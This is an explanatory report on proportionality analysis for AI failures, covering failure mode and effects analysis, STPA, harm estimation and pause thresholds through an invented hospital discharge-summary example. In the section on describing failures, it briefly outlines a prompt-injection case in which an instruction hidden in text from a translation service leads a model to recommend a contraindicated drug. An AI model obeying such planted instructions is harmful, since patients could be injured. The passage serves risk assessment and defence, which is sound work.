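# Proportionality analysis for AI failures: estimating worst-case harm and setting thresholds for pause or withdrawal

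## What a proportionality analysis is

A proportionality analysis is a structured comparison of the harm an AI system could do with the benefits people expect from it. It is used to decide whether to run the system, on what conditions, and when to stop. Hospital boards, transport operators, public authorities and AI developers all have to revisit that decision because models, users and working routines keep changing after launch. A finding that "the benefits outweigh the risks" settles only whether to run the system. Someone still has to write down which safeguards the finding depends on and what new evidence would reverse it.

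In an invented example, a hospital group uses AI to draft 100,000 discharge summaries a year. A discharge summary is a letter to the patient and family doctor that lists what happened in hospital and which medicines the patient should now take. A clinician reads each draft, corrects it and signs it. The failure considered here is a draft that omits a change to the dose of a blood thinner. Too much of the drug can cause bleeding and too little can let a clot form, so a family doctor who keeps prescribing the old dose may injure the patient.

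Real hospitals are already close to this. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that drafts generated from electronic health records lowered safety risks and that clinicians approved them. *NHS Deploys Microsoft AI to Cut Administrative Burden* (Potter, 2026) reports that the British health service is also giving more than 500,000 clinicians and support staff a general AI office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, to cut paperwork.

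### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering.

| Term | Meaning | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | A specific way in which a system, or a step in its use, can go wrong | The draft omits a change to the blood-thinner dose |
| Hazard | A state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, whether or not any part has failed | The family doctor holds a signed summary with the wrong dose |
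| Harm | Damage to people, their rights, property or institutions | The patient takes the wrong dose and bleeds internally |
| Severity | How bad a harm is, counting its gravity, the number of people affected and whether anyone can undo it | A bruise heals; a bleed into the brain may disable for life |
| Exposure | The number of people, decisions or transactions that a failure could reach in a given time | A year's summaries for patients whose blood-thinner dose changed |
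| Baseline | What would happen without the AI system | Clinicians write every summary themselves and sometimes omit a dose change |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after safeguards are in place | Injuries from omissions that the signing clinician overlooks |
| Risk threshold | A limit stated as an amount of risk | A maximum yearly probability of a death from an omitted dose change |
| Capability threshold | A limit stated as something a model is able to do, as a stand-in for risk | A model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen |
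| Trigger | The observable measurement or event that shows a system has crossed a threshold, and sets off an agreed response | An audit finds more omitted dose changes than the hospital group agreed to accept |

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage, for example because a pharmacist queries the old dose. The guide counts only harm to health, property and the environment. That is too narrow for AI, because organisations also use it to help decide who gets a loan or a welfare payment, and an applicant who is wrongly refused loses something without being injured.

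The guide also advises against the word "safe". It prefers "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because readers may take "safety" as a promise that no risk remains, and every product carries some risk. The advice also suits AI systems. A hospital board learns little from hearing that a drafting system is safe unless it is also told what risk remains and who has accepted it.

The choice of baseline can reverse a verdict. Yesil notes that rushed doctors routinely write incomplete discharge summaries. If a clinician working alone would have left out the same dose change, the AI system did not add that harm, though it may add others that no clinician would have caused.

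### Failure and harm

Many failures hurt nobody. The clinician may notice the missing dose change before signing, or the patient may remember the conversation on the ward and ask. The Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation*, an explainer for makers of medical devices, explains that wrong information, such as an incorrect display, injures no one directly but is part of a chain of causes that can end in injury. The hospital group needs to count both omissions and injuries, because a year without injuries may mean either that the checks work or that the patients were lucky.

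The person in that chain can also make things worse. *If the AI-enabled system did not work as intended*, a training card for British defence staff, compares an autonomous weapon with a system that only gives advice. In the card's worst-case discussion, the advisory system has the greater potential for harm, because a person who trusts it may make a strategic decision based on a false recommendation. Something similar happens with the discharge summary, on a much smaller scale. A clinician's signature gives the incomplete summary a doctor's authority, so the next reader has less reason to check it.

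Harm can also arise when nothing has failed. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that most software-related losses today come from software that did exactly what its developers intended, in a setting where that behaviour was unsafe. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give examples in *STPA Handbook*, a manual of hazard analysis. A car-rental company in Washington state fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled cars travelling on a ferry, and tow trucks had to clear the decks. On the Mars Polar Lander, the legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected the signals, but nobody had put them into the software requirements, so the software treated them as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

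The same problem has arisen with AI in American health care. Masaar, a group working on law and technology, describes an algorithm from the company Optum that under-referred people of colour to support programmes. Its developers had trained it to predict spending, and people who seek less care when ill generate less spending. Masaar's account is second-hand and brief, but it seems clear enough that the algorithm accurately predicted the wrong quantity.

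The hospital group could have the same problem. Suppose a specialist changes the dose by telephone and nobody updates the medication list. The AI system copies the list, the clinician checks the draft against the list, and the patient goes home with the wrong dose. A search for broken parts would find no fault in the software. This is why Leveson and Thomas want analysts to define hazards at the level of the whole system, without naming a cause. The hazard "a patient leaves hospital with a summary that gives the wrong dose" covers the AI omission, the outdated list and a clinician's typing error.

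### Two traditions

The word "proportionality" comes from the courts. *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality* (Reed, 2026) traces the idea to Aristotle and Magna Carta, and the modern test to German administrative law. *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence* (Grimm, 2007) records that Germany's Constitutional Court has applied the test since the late 1950s to laws that limit fundamental rights. From there it spread across Europe. Reed, who is President of the UK Supreme Court, set out the leading British version in a sanctions case about whether the Treasury could shut an Iranian bank out of London's financial markets to hinder a nuclear programme. Judges work through four questions, starting with the importance of the aim and ending with the balance of harm against benefit. They review someone else's decision and do not simply substitute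 their own. Reed argues that this structure makes value judgments more explicit.

In Britain, the rule engineers use to decide whether a risk is acceptable also came from a court case. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The judges said the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and could omit a precaution only if these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, interprets this as a deliberate bias towards safety that grows with the size of the risk. Regulators also classify risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes this scheme as applying even to risks that nobody can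 quantify.

European Union law requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced, but regulators have no established method for judging whether the testing they demand of AI developers is proportionate, according to Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*. The EU's AI Act defines risk as engineers do, by probability and severity, and applies this definition to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. But Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found that the European Commission had presented no specific method for calculating risk, either in its original impact assessment or in its recent guidelines. Engineers can supply much of what is missing, including estimates of exposure, graded scales of severity and a fixed point of comparison.

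The engineers' approach overlooks the purpose of the activity and the rights of the people it affects. Under Britain's main workplace-safety law, HSE's inspectors consider only health, safety and welfare. They assess risk to a hypothetical person, such as someone in good health who works exactly forty hours a week with the hazard. If a business could not exist without a dangerous design, they cannot reject the design to stop the business and can only ask how to make it less dangerous.

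*Proportionality Study* (Chung and Crafer, 2025), written for the AI-audit charity ForHumanity, gives the example of a city that wants facial-recognition cameras in its parks to reduce violent crime. An engineer could measure how often the cameras misidentify people. The legal test also requires the city to consider whether better lighting or more patrols would achieve the same goal with less intrusion, and whether the gain in safety justifies the remaining intrusion.

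Some lawyers object that putting a number on a right is a contradiction in terms. Gasiola and colleagues answer that a ranking is often enough, and that judges already rank rights whenever they hold that one outweighs another. The 2022 proposal *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* scores the gravity of a harm to rights, with irreversible injury in the top class, and adds a score for the number of people affected. Such scores help an organisation decide what to look at first, but they are still judgments, and a score of four does not mean that a harm is twice as bad as one that scores two.

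### From description to stopping rule

The steps come in a fixed order because each uses the result of the one before. Analysts first describe how the system can fail, often using failure mode and effects analysis, which lists what can go wrong with each part and what would follow. They then estimate the expected harm, which is the average harm over a period. They separately estimate the reasonable worst case, the most harmful scenario that is still plausible enough to plan for, because an average can hide a rare disaster. Finally, they measure the benefit against the same baseline and weigh it against the harm.

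If the balance favours running the system, it does so only within limits, which become the thresholds. Each threshold needs a trigger that somebody monitors and a response to that trigger. The response may be a pause (a temporary stop, with conditions for restarting), a rollback to an earlier version, or withdrawal (lasting removal from use). The response also needs a fallback, either people or a simpler system to take over the work. Without one, a hospital group whose audit goes badly has to choose between a faulty drafting system and no summaries.

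Official guidance follows much of this order. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) takes public bodies from identifying risks to scoring them, comparing the scores with the organisation's "risk appetite", treating the risks and monitoring them. The organisation has to set its appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to accept, before it plans any treatment. The toolkit describes this as the most challenging part of the exercise. It also notes that an AI system has no final version to validate, so a team has to repeat the sequence when the model or its use changes.

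### Why the thresholds come before the launch

Once a system is running, the people who would have to stop it have reasons to continue. The most obvious is money, since the hospital group has already paid for the software and given the clinicians' writing time to other work. Another is reputation, because stopping means admitting that the launch was a mistake. Leveson describes the same financial pressure in engineering projects, where late changes to requirements can cost enough to make the project fail, and where the people checking for safety feel pressure not to find anything serious. As an example of the result, she cites the British Nimrod aircraft that crashed at Kandahar in 2006. The accident report concluded that the safety work had concentrated on showing the aircraft was safe, when it should have looked for what was unsafe.

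Habit is slower and harder to see. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) describes organisations drifting into a high-risk state through a series of small adaptations, "without any particular decision to do so". If the number of omitted dose changes rises slightly each month, no single month stands out as the time to stop. Warnings alone may not stop the drift. Company audits had identified serious risks at the Texas City refinery before the explosion there, and nobody intervened.

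These cases come from investigations of disasters, so we cannot use them to estimate how often organisations under the same pressure stopped in time. They do show that organisations under this pressure can carry on despite written evidence of danger. If a limit was agreed beforehand, the person who wants to stop can at least cite it.

The method of measurement also needs to be set in advance. An organisation that chooses its own measure can make its risk look smaller, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". For example, the chance that any one discharge summary leads to a serious bleed is very small, but the chance that at least one of 100,000 does so within a year is much larger. A project manager could quote the smaller figure without saying anything false. Collecting little data can also make the risk look smaller, because on one interpretation of probability, a harm that nobody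 has recorded has a probability of zero.

The judges in *Edwards* had already said, in the passage that Bampton (2025) quotes, that the owner must do the computation "at a point of time anterior to the accident".

A fair objection is that a threshold set before launch may be too strict or too lax, because that is when people know least about how the system will behave. ISO/IEC accept this and call for reviewing the tolerable level of risk as technology and knowledge develop. But a planned review is different from moving the limit because the system has just crossed it. If the hospital group comes to think it could accept more omitted dose changes, it can argue for that at the next review, in front of people who do not run the system, and keep to the old limit until they agree.

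## Describing how the system can fail

If a hospital group writes "the AI may hallucinate" in its risk register, nobody can yet estimate or monitor that risk. To hallucinate here means to state something the source material does not support. The entry doesn't specify which statement would be false, who would act on it, or who might notice. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) criticizes the same vagueness in security work on health-care systems built on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that read and write text. Analysts list threats by name but have no basis for judging how likely each one is or how much damage it would do. Nagaraja and Bahsi instead write each threat as a sequence: what must already be true, what happens, and what harm results. For example, they expand "An attacker injects a malicious prompt" into a sequence in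 which a system reads text from an outside translation service without checking it, an attacker hides an instruction in that text, and the model recommends a drug the patient must not take.

Accidental failures need the same treatment, with a few more fields. For the invented hospital group, the hallucination entry turns into at least two.

| Field | Invented dose | Omitted dose change |
|---|---|---|
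| Function | List the medicines the patient should now take | Tell the family doctor what changed in hospital |
| How it goes wrong | The draft gives a blood-thinner dose that appears nowhere in the record | The draft leaves out a change to the blood-thinner dose |
| Cause | The record has a gap and the model fills it with a typical dose | The change is in a ward note and the model relies on the medication list |
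| Who is affected | Any patient on a blood thinner | Patients whose dose changed during the stay |
| What should catch it | The signing clinician, who compares the draft with the record | The signing clinician, who looks for the change in the draft; later, a pharmacist who queries the old dose |
| What somebody would observe | A dose in the draft with no match in the record | A dose change in the record with no match in the signed summary |

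Omissions need their own entry because they are a different failure from hallucination, as Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues point out in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*. They may also be more common. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* reports an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%, based on 12,999 clinician-annotated sentences from clinical notes. The two failures also call for different checks. A clinician reading the output can question an invented dose, but has to start from the record to find a change that was left out.

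Some of what goes into such a table is guesswork, and the entry should show which parts. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), which proposes a format for medical devices, includes a field for assumptions that an expert has to review. Its example is an infusion pump whose alarm sounds late when the line is blocked, so the patient keeps receiving too little of a drug. The entry assumes that staff rely on the alarm as their main warning. The hospital group's table assumes that clinicians check drafts with the patient's record open. If they check from memory, the main safeguard against omissions is much weaker than it appears in the table.

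Describing the mechanism of a failure precisely also makes a specific fix possible. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) sets out a way for clinicians to review AI failures by trigger, mechanism, effect on care and remedy, and applies it to five short case descriptions. In one, the AI recommends an antibiotic for a child without using the child's weight. The remedy is to require a weight-based calculation, display the result and check it against the normal dose range. A description such as "the AI may give wrong doses" would be too vague to lead to this remedy.

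### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the usual way to produce such entries for a whole process. The US military introduced it in 1949, and it reached health care in the early 1990s. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes five steps. An organisation chooses a process, usually a risky one, and assembles a team from several professions. The team draws a flowchart of the process and writes down what could go wrong at each stage, why, and with what effect. It then scores each failure and recommends changes.

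The hospital group's flowchart would run from the patient's record to the draft, the clinician's check, the signature, the letter and the family doctor's next prescription. A ward clinician, a pharmacist, a software engineer and a family doctor would each know a part of the process that the others do not. After the group has made its changes, the team scores the failures again, because a new safeguard alters the risk and can cause new failures.

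Each failure gets three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the result could be. Occurrence is how often the failure happens. On the scale that Shebl and colleagues' teams used, a five meant once every six months and a nine meant once every three or four days. A high detection score means that people are unlikely to notice the failure. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, between 1 and 1,000. The team sets a cut-off and has to reduce the risk of any failure above it, typically by making the failure rarer or easier to spot. The method is still standard practice in radiotherapy, where *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that 48 of 62 studies used FMEA.

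An occurrence score means little without a unit. The 3.45% omission rate above is per sentence. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospital paperwork, cites a pilot study of 356 AI-written consultation notes in which 18% of the notes had omissions. The two figures come from different systems, but part of the gap must be due to the unit, since a note has many sentences and a single omission is enough for it to be counted. A team that used a per-sentence rate to score whole summaries would set the occurrence score too low.

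Detection is probably the hardest of the three to score for an omitted dose change. A second language model could check the drafts, but according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models in this role confirm what a clinical note contains and overlook what it lacks. The study's workaround is to extract the facts one by one, grade how critical each is, and flag the note if any critical fact appears to be missing. The physician who validated the grading was also an author and had designed the instruments. The hospital group could run its own test by deleting dose changes from finished summaries and counting how many of the deletions the checker catches. Until it does, it has no good reason to lower the detection score.

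### The trouble with multiplying

The three scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. As with scores for harm to rights, double the score does not mean double the harm, so multiplying the scores together gives a number with no clear meaning.

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) lists failures in lung radiotherapy at a British hospital. One is loading the wrong scan, or an incomplete one, into the software that plans the radiation. It scored nine for severity, two for occurrence and two for detection, which multiply to 36. If appointment letters sometimes went out a few days late, and this scored three, four and three, the product would also be 36, even though only the scan error could kill someone.

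Shebl and colleagues, drawing on earlier engineering work, list more oddities. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products of the three scores. The two highest are 1,000 and 900, and it is unclear what the gap between them represents. The effect of a small change in one score also depends on the others, so an extra point of severity adds more when the failure is mild and frequent than when it is grave and uncommon. For example, failures scored 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both come to 192, but one more point of severity raises the first to 256 and the second only to 216.

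Machine learning failures tend to be hard to detect, and multiplying scores for occurrence, severity and detection can also mislead for this reason. In an example from *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), a wrong prediction from a fragile model scores three for occurrence, eight for severity and ten for detection, giving a product of 240. A wrong treatment caused by a faulty prescription has the maximum severity of ten but a product of only 40, because it is rarer and much easier to notice. It may be right to work on the model first, but the product doesn't show that the model error ranks higher because it is hard to detect. A board might conclude that the error is six times as dangerous.

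Gilmore and Rowbottom's remedy is to subtract one from each score and write the three digits side by side, with severity first, instead of multiplying the scores. The wrong scan becomes 811 and the late letter 232. By risk priority number, their top failure was coaching a patient's breathing when it was not needed (5 × 8 × 10 = 400), and treating the wrong patient, at 40, did not make the top ten. With severity first, treating the wrong patient came joint third and the breathing error dropped out of the top ten. The code also has a fault, since a very rare failure of severity ten will always rank above a daily failure of severity nine, but anyone can see from the digits why a failure ranks where it does.

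Another remedy is a colour-coded grid of likelihood against severity. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) used a five-by-five grid at a London service for patients on blood thinners. The team put every amber or red failure through a decision tree to determine whether it needed further work. Of 72 failures, 42 did, and 12 of those were red.

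Changing how the scores are arranged doesn't help if the scorers disagree about what they are scoring. When Gilmore and Rowbottom's seven-person team first scored 34 failures separately, their scores for half of the failures differed by more than five points on at least one of the ten-point scales. The team settled the differences in a meeting. This produces a single number, but the minutes should also record how far apart the initial scores were.

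### The Geneva study

A study at the Geneva University Hospitals is the closest real counterpart to the invented hospital group. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) to AI-written clinical summaries. FMECA is FMEA with an explicit ranking of failures by how much they matter. Health-care teams usually rank failures in FMEA too, so the two names overlap in practice.

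Eight experts from several disciplines reviewed the literature, brainstormed and settled on 14 failure modes. They also defined five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. GPT-OSS 120B, an openly available model, wrote 36 discharge summaries from the real records of four patients, and reviewers annotated them independently in two rounds. Agreement between reviewers improved in the second round, reaching "moderate-to-substantial" on which failure modes a summary contained and "good" on severity and detectability. The reviewers rated the method's usability at 79.2 out of 100 on an adapted standard questionnaire and said they were confident in their ratings.

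That is encouraging, because a scale is no use for setting limits if reviewers interpret it differently. But a hospital can learn very little about rare failures from 36 summaries. If a failure spoils one summary in a hundred, the chance that it never appears in 36 independent summaries is 0.99^36, or about 70%. The same failure would spoil about 1,000 of the 100,000 summaries the hospital group produces each year. The Geneva summaries were also not independent, since they averaged nine per patient. Four patients cannot represent the range of illnesses and drug changes on a general ward, and if none of them had a change of blood thinner, the failure in the hospital example could not have occurred.

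Agreement also has to hold for the most serious grades, because those drive decisions. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors in three AI systems that write clinical notes, compared a physician's severity grades with those of two language models working together. The grades matched exactly in 14 of 20 cases and never differed by more than one grade. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.63, but agreement on the top grade was weaker. Of the seven facts the models had graded as critical, the physician graded only three that way. The evidence is thin, because there were only 20 cases and the physician had written the grading rules, but it suggests that the hospital group should ask how well its reviewers agree on the worst failures as well as overall.

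Bednarczyk and colleagues tested whether people could apply the scales consistently, but even perfect agreement would not show that the scores are right. Finding out whether a high score predicts injury would require following patients after discharge.

### Unsafe interactions

An FMEA team looks for failures in each part and step of a process. It could easily miss the outdated medication list, where every part did its job. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas teach in their handbook, is designed for such cases. Its users treat safety as a problem of control. A controller (a person or a computer) acts on a process, receives feedback and keeps an internal model of the process's state. If the model is wrong, an action that is normally correct can be dangerous. In *STPA Introduction 2024*, Thomas (2024) uses this approach to analyse a case like the Mars Polar Lander's,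 in which the computer disabled the thrusters in mid-air because its internal model wrongly had the craft on the ground.

Thomas (2020) sets out the four steps of the analysis in an earlier *STPA Introduction*. Analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could produce them. To find the unsafe actions, they ask four questions about each action in the diagram. In the hospital group, one such action is the clinician's check of the draft, including any corrections.

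| Question | The clinician's check of the draft |
|---|---|
| Can harm follow if the action does not happen? | The clinician signs an incomplete draft unread |
| Can harm follow if it does happen? | The draft has the right new dose, taken from a ward note, and the clinician "corrects" it to match an outdated list |
| Can harm follow if it comes too early, too late or out of order? | The clinician checks in the morning and a specialist changes the dose in the afternoon |
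| Can harm follow if it stops too soon or goes on too long? | The clinician stops reading before the list of medicines, or takes so long that the patient goes home without a summary |

An FMEA team is likely to miss the failure in the second row, where the AI system got the dose right and the clinician's check introduced the error. A team that has listed the check as a safeguard has little reason to ask how it could do damage. Correcting a draft to match the medication list is good practice when the list is current. Because the context makes the action unsafe, an STPA entry has to state the circumstances along with the action.

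In the last step, the analysts ask why a clinician would make that correction. Perhaps the specialist gave the new dose by telephone and nobody was responsible for entering it. The screen doesn't show when the list was last updated, so the clinician assumes it is current. The hospital group could address both problems without changing the AI model, by requiring staff to enter telephoned changes before discharge and showing the time of the last update beside the list.

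Most experience with STPA comes from aircraft, spacecraft and industrial plants. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani et al., 2022) describes FMEA and STPA as complementary ways to look for social and ethical risks in machine learning. It notes that earlier work had mostly argued for the methods in theory, and that few researchers had asked industry practitioners about them. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), the group used both methods to examine the development of text-to-image AI, covering the model and the processes and interactions around it. They did not complete a full analysis with either method, so the study shows that STPA can be used on ordinary AI products but not how many hazards it would find or miss.

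### What incident records add

Incident records can reveal failures that a team might not think of on its own. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 publicly reported incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. For each incident, it records who was harmed, what the harm was and which failures led to it. It identifies 14 failure modes, which are unrelated to the 14 in the Geneva list. Most incidents arose from the way people used the system, and malicious use was common. Most also harmed someone other than the user, whereas an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds found the reverse.

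The discharge summary fits the newer pattern because the clinician uses the system but the patient is injured. A failure description that covers only what appears on the clinician's screen would leave out the injury.

These databases are useful for finding possible entries, but they are a poor source of occurrence scores because, as Li and colleagues warn, reported incidents probably do not represent what happens. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so they rarely include harms that build up over months or years, such as a gradual loss of skill. Reports also leave out details. In one, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and nobody could tell whether that was the wrong decision. The researchers treated such cases as if the worst had happened. Because they had only public information, they could not inspect the parts of the systems that failed.

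An organisation's own records are more useful, because staff can go back and ask what happened. Gilmore and Rowbottom collected 38 incident reports from two years of lung radiotherapy and used them to add four failure modes to their analysis. No patient had come to serious harm. Of the reports, 34 were near misses or departures from procedure, and four were minor radiation incidents. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a pilot test of a more systematic process. A safety officer trained in FMEA checked reports that seemed to describe something new against the failure modes already on file.

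Records can also cast doubt on the scores. Shebl and colleagues compared two hospital teams' scores for a pair of antibiotics with three years of incident reports and found little relationship. The teams had given one failure a nine for occurrence, meaning every three or four days, while staff who reported that type of incident called it rare. Staff may report only a fraction of incidents, or the teams may have overestimated how often they happen, and the comparison doesn't show which. On severity, Shebl and colleagues suggest that a person filing a report has usually seen how the patient fared, while a team looking ahead tends to imagine the worst.

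### How much the lists miss

A common objection to all these methods is that no list of failures is ever complete, so an analysis built on one gives false comfort. The evidence supports the claim that the lists are incomplete. Three hospital studies have compared a finished analysis with another source.

| Study | Analysis | Compared with | Not in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potts and colleagues | Health-care FMEA | 61 risks from a "what if" workshop | 33 (54%) |
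| Potts and colleagues | "What if" workshop | 72 risks from health-care FMEA | 42 (58%) |
| Shebl and colleagues | FMEA by two teams | 22 incident reports | 9 (41%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | FMEA | 38 incident reports | 13 (34%) |

The "what if" workshop used the Structured What If Technique, in which a facilitator goes through a process and asks what would happen if each step went differently. Potts and colleagues ran both workshops on the same day, with the same facilitators and matched groups of five. They used the overlap between the risks each group found to estimate a total of 190, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. The two workshops together found about 110 risks, leaving about 80 that neither group mentioned. The true total is probably higher, because the method assumes that every risk is equally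 easy to find, and obvious risks tend to turn up in both workshops and inflate the overlap.

The kinds of failure the teams missed matter more than the number. In the antibiotic study, seven of the nine unforeseen incidents were omitted doses, which were also the failures that staff reported most often. The experienced hospital teams had considered steps done wrongly but overlooked steps not done at all. At the blood-thinner service, investigations of past incidents had identified communication with family doctors as a central problem, but participants in both workshops almost ignored it. Their process diagram covered only the steps under the service's own control. The FMEA group did raise the question of whether patients understood their treatment, but left it off the final list because it did not fit the diagram. A hospital group would repeat that mistake, with the same kind of drug, if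 its analysis of its drafting software stopped at the signature.

These percentages come from small studies of ordinary care without AI. Each also compares one incomplete list with another, so none gives the true share of failures missed. A longer list is not necessarily better. Gilmore and Rowbottom cite analyses of radiosurgery, a single form of treatment, that list from 86 to 409 failure modes, depending partly on how finely the team divides the work. The longest of these analyses took 258 hours, while Gilmore and Rowbottom's own analysis listed 36 failure modes and took about 30 hours.

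The objection is stronger for LLM systems. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, start from the usual formula for total risk, which multiplies each event's yearly frequency by its consequence and adds up the results. Leaving an event off the list always makes the total too low. They argue that LLM systems are too new and too complex for anyone to list every event, especially when attackers adapt. They propose borrowing protections that work without a full list, such as several different filters in a row, or a design that hands over to a person whenever something unusual happens.

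Language models can help with the search, though the published results are modest. In *Structured Document Generation for Industrial Equipment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) had models draft FMEA content and evaluated it on 71 pieces of equipment. They report a precision of 0.91, so about nine in ten generated items were correct, and a recall of 0.669, so the models missed about a third of what they should have found. Because the test compares a model's output with a reference answer, it cannot show whether the model finds failures that the experts overlooked, which is the concern behind the completeness objection. Gutfraind and Bier asked a model to match known protections to each part of a software project. Most of the raw suggestions were infeasible or too complex, but some were interesting. Both experiments used models that are now well over a year old, and current ones may do much better.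 Asking a model for more candidates has little downside if somebody who knows the work decides which to keep.

Potts and colleagues conclude that an organisation should combine several methods, including at least one based on real past incidents, and should record issues that seem out of scope and review them regularly. A list of failures gives false comfort when people treat it as finished. When the hospital group audits its summaries, it can record how many of the errors match no entry on its list. If that share grows after a model update, the description is out of date, and so are any estimates based on it.

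## Estimating how much harm a failure would cause

Once a hospital group has described a failure, it can estimate the harm with a multiplication:

expected harm per use = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity

P stands for "the probability of". Srivastava and Sah (2026) derive the formula in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. If there is no loss without harm, the average loss is the probability of harm times the average loss when harm occurs. They assume that harm follows only failures, although it could also follow correct operation, so the probability of harm is the probability of a failure times the probability that the failure leads to harm. Multiplying the average loss by exposure gives the expected harm for a year.

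In the invented hospital group, suppose that 0.2% of summaries omit a change to a blood-thinner dose, that the signing clinician misses 20% of these omissions, and that 5% of the missed ones lead to a serious injury:

100,000 summaries × 0.2% × 20% × 5% = 2 serious injuries a year

Of the 200 omissions, the clinician misses 40, and two of those lead to a serious injury. The probability of harm given failure is the chance that the clinician misses an omission (20%) times the chance that a missed omission leads to a serious injury (5%), or 1%. The group does not score severity separately because it is counting only serious injuries.

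The two injuries are a gross figure, which includes any that would have happened without the AI system. *R-BED*, a specification for evaluating AI systems (Srivastava, 2026), subtracts the loss that would have occurred anyway and notes that the difference can be negative. The group therefore needs to know how many such injuries it would have with human-written summaries.

The group can also use the formula to estimate the effect of changing the system. A better model that halved the omission rate would prevent one injury a year, and so would a checking routine that halved the share of omissions clinicians miss. If the group dropped the clinician's check altogether, all 200 omissions would go uncorrected and the expected harm would rise to ten injuries a year. Srivastava and Sah focus mainly on this effect of automation. They argue that organisations spend too much on improving models and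 too little on oversight, but their argument is theoretical and they have no data on spending.

Srivastava and Sah's historical example shows that their formula is of little use without evidence. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software release reactivated old code. Srivastava and Sah assume a 0.9 probability that the failure would cause harm and a maximum loss of $500 million, then solve for the probability of failure and get 0.98. Different assumptions would have given a different probability, and the calculation treats a single actual loss as an average. They also estimate that better testing would have cut the expected loss to $45 million, which follows only if their assumed figures are right.

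Assuming that harm requires a failure also leaves out cases such as the outdated medication list. In his later specification, Srivastava estimates harm from intended behaviour separately, without a failure term. He does the same for misuse, starting with the probability that somebody will attempt it. The averages can then be added, as long as nobody counts the same injury twice. The figure of two injuries covers only one line of the hospital group's list, and each of the other lines needs its own estimate.

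### How well each number is known

The omission rate is the easiest to measure, because the group can compare drafts with patients' records. Published studies give only a rough idea of what the group would find. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital scored 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones AI had written, and found the AI versions less complete than the physicians' and about as correct. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of ward-round records for poisoned patients, found an average of 1.45 omissions per record in GPT-5.1's records and 0.68 in physicians'.

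Neither study isolates changes to blood-thinner doses, so neither can replace an audit of the group's own summaries. The audit also has to use the right denominator, because the 0.2% is a share of all summaries, including those of patients who take no blood thinner. The rate among patients whose dose changed would be much higher. Estimating a rate as low as 0.2% precisely from a sample is a separate problem, and it matters most for the worst case.

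The share that clinicians miss is less certain, and 20% may be optimistic. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 (65% to 75%) did not deal with the errors adequately. If the hospital group's clinicians missed 70% of omissions, the expected harm would be seven injuries a year.

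*For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a more encouraging finding that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, so about an eighth remained. At that rate, the group would expect 1.2 injuries a year. But a garbled word is visible on the page, whereas the paper warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

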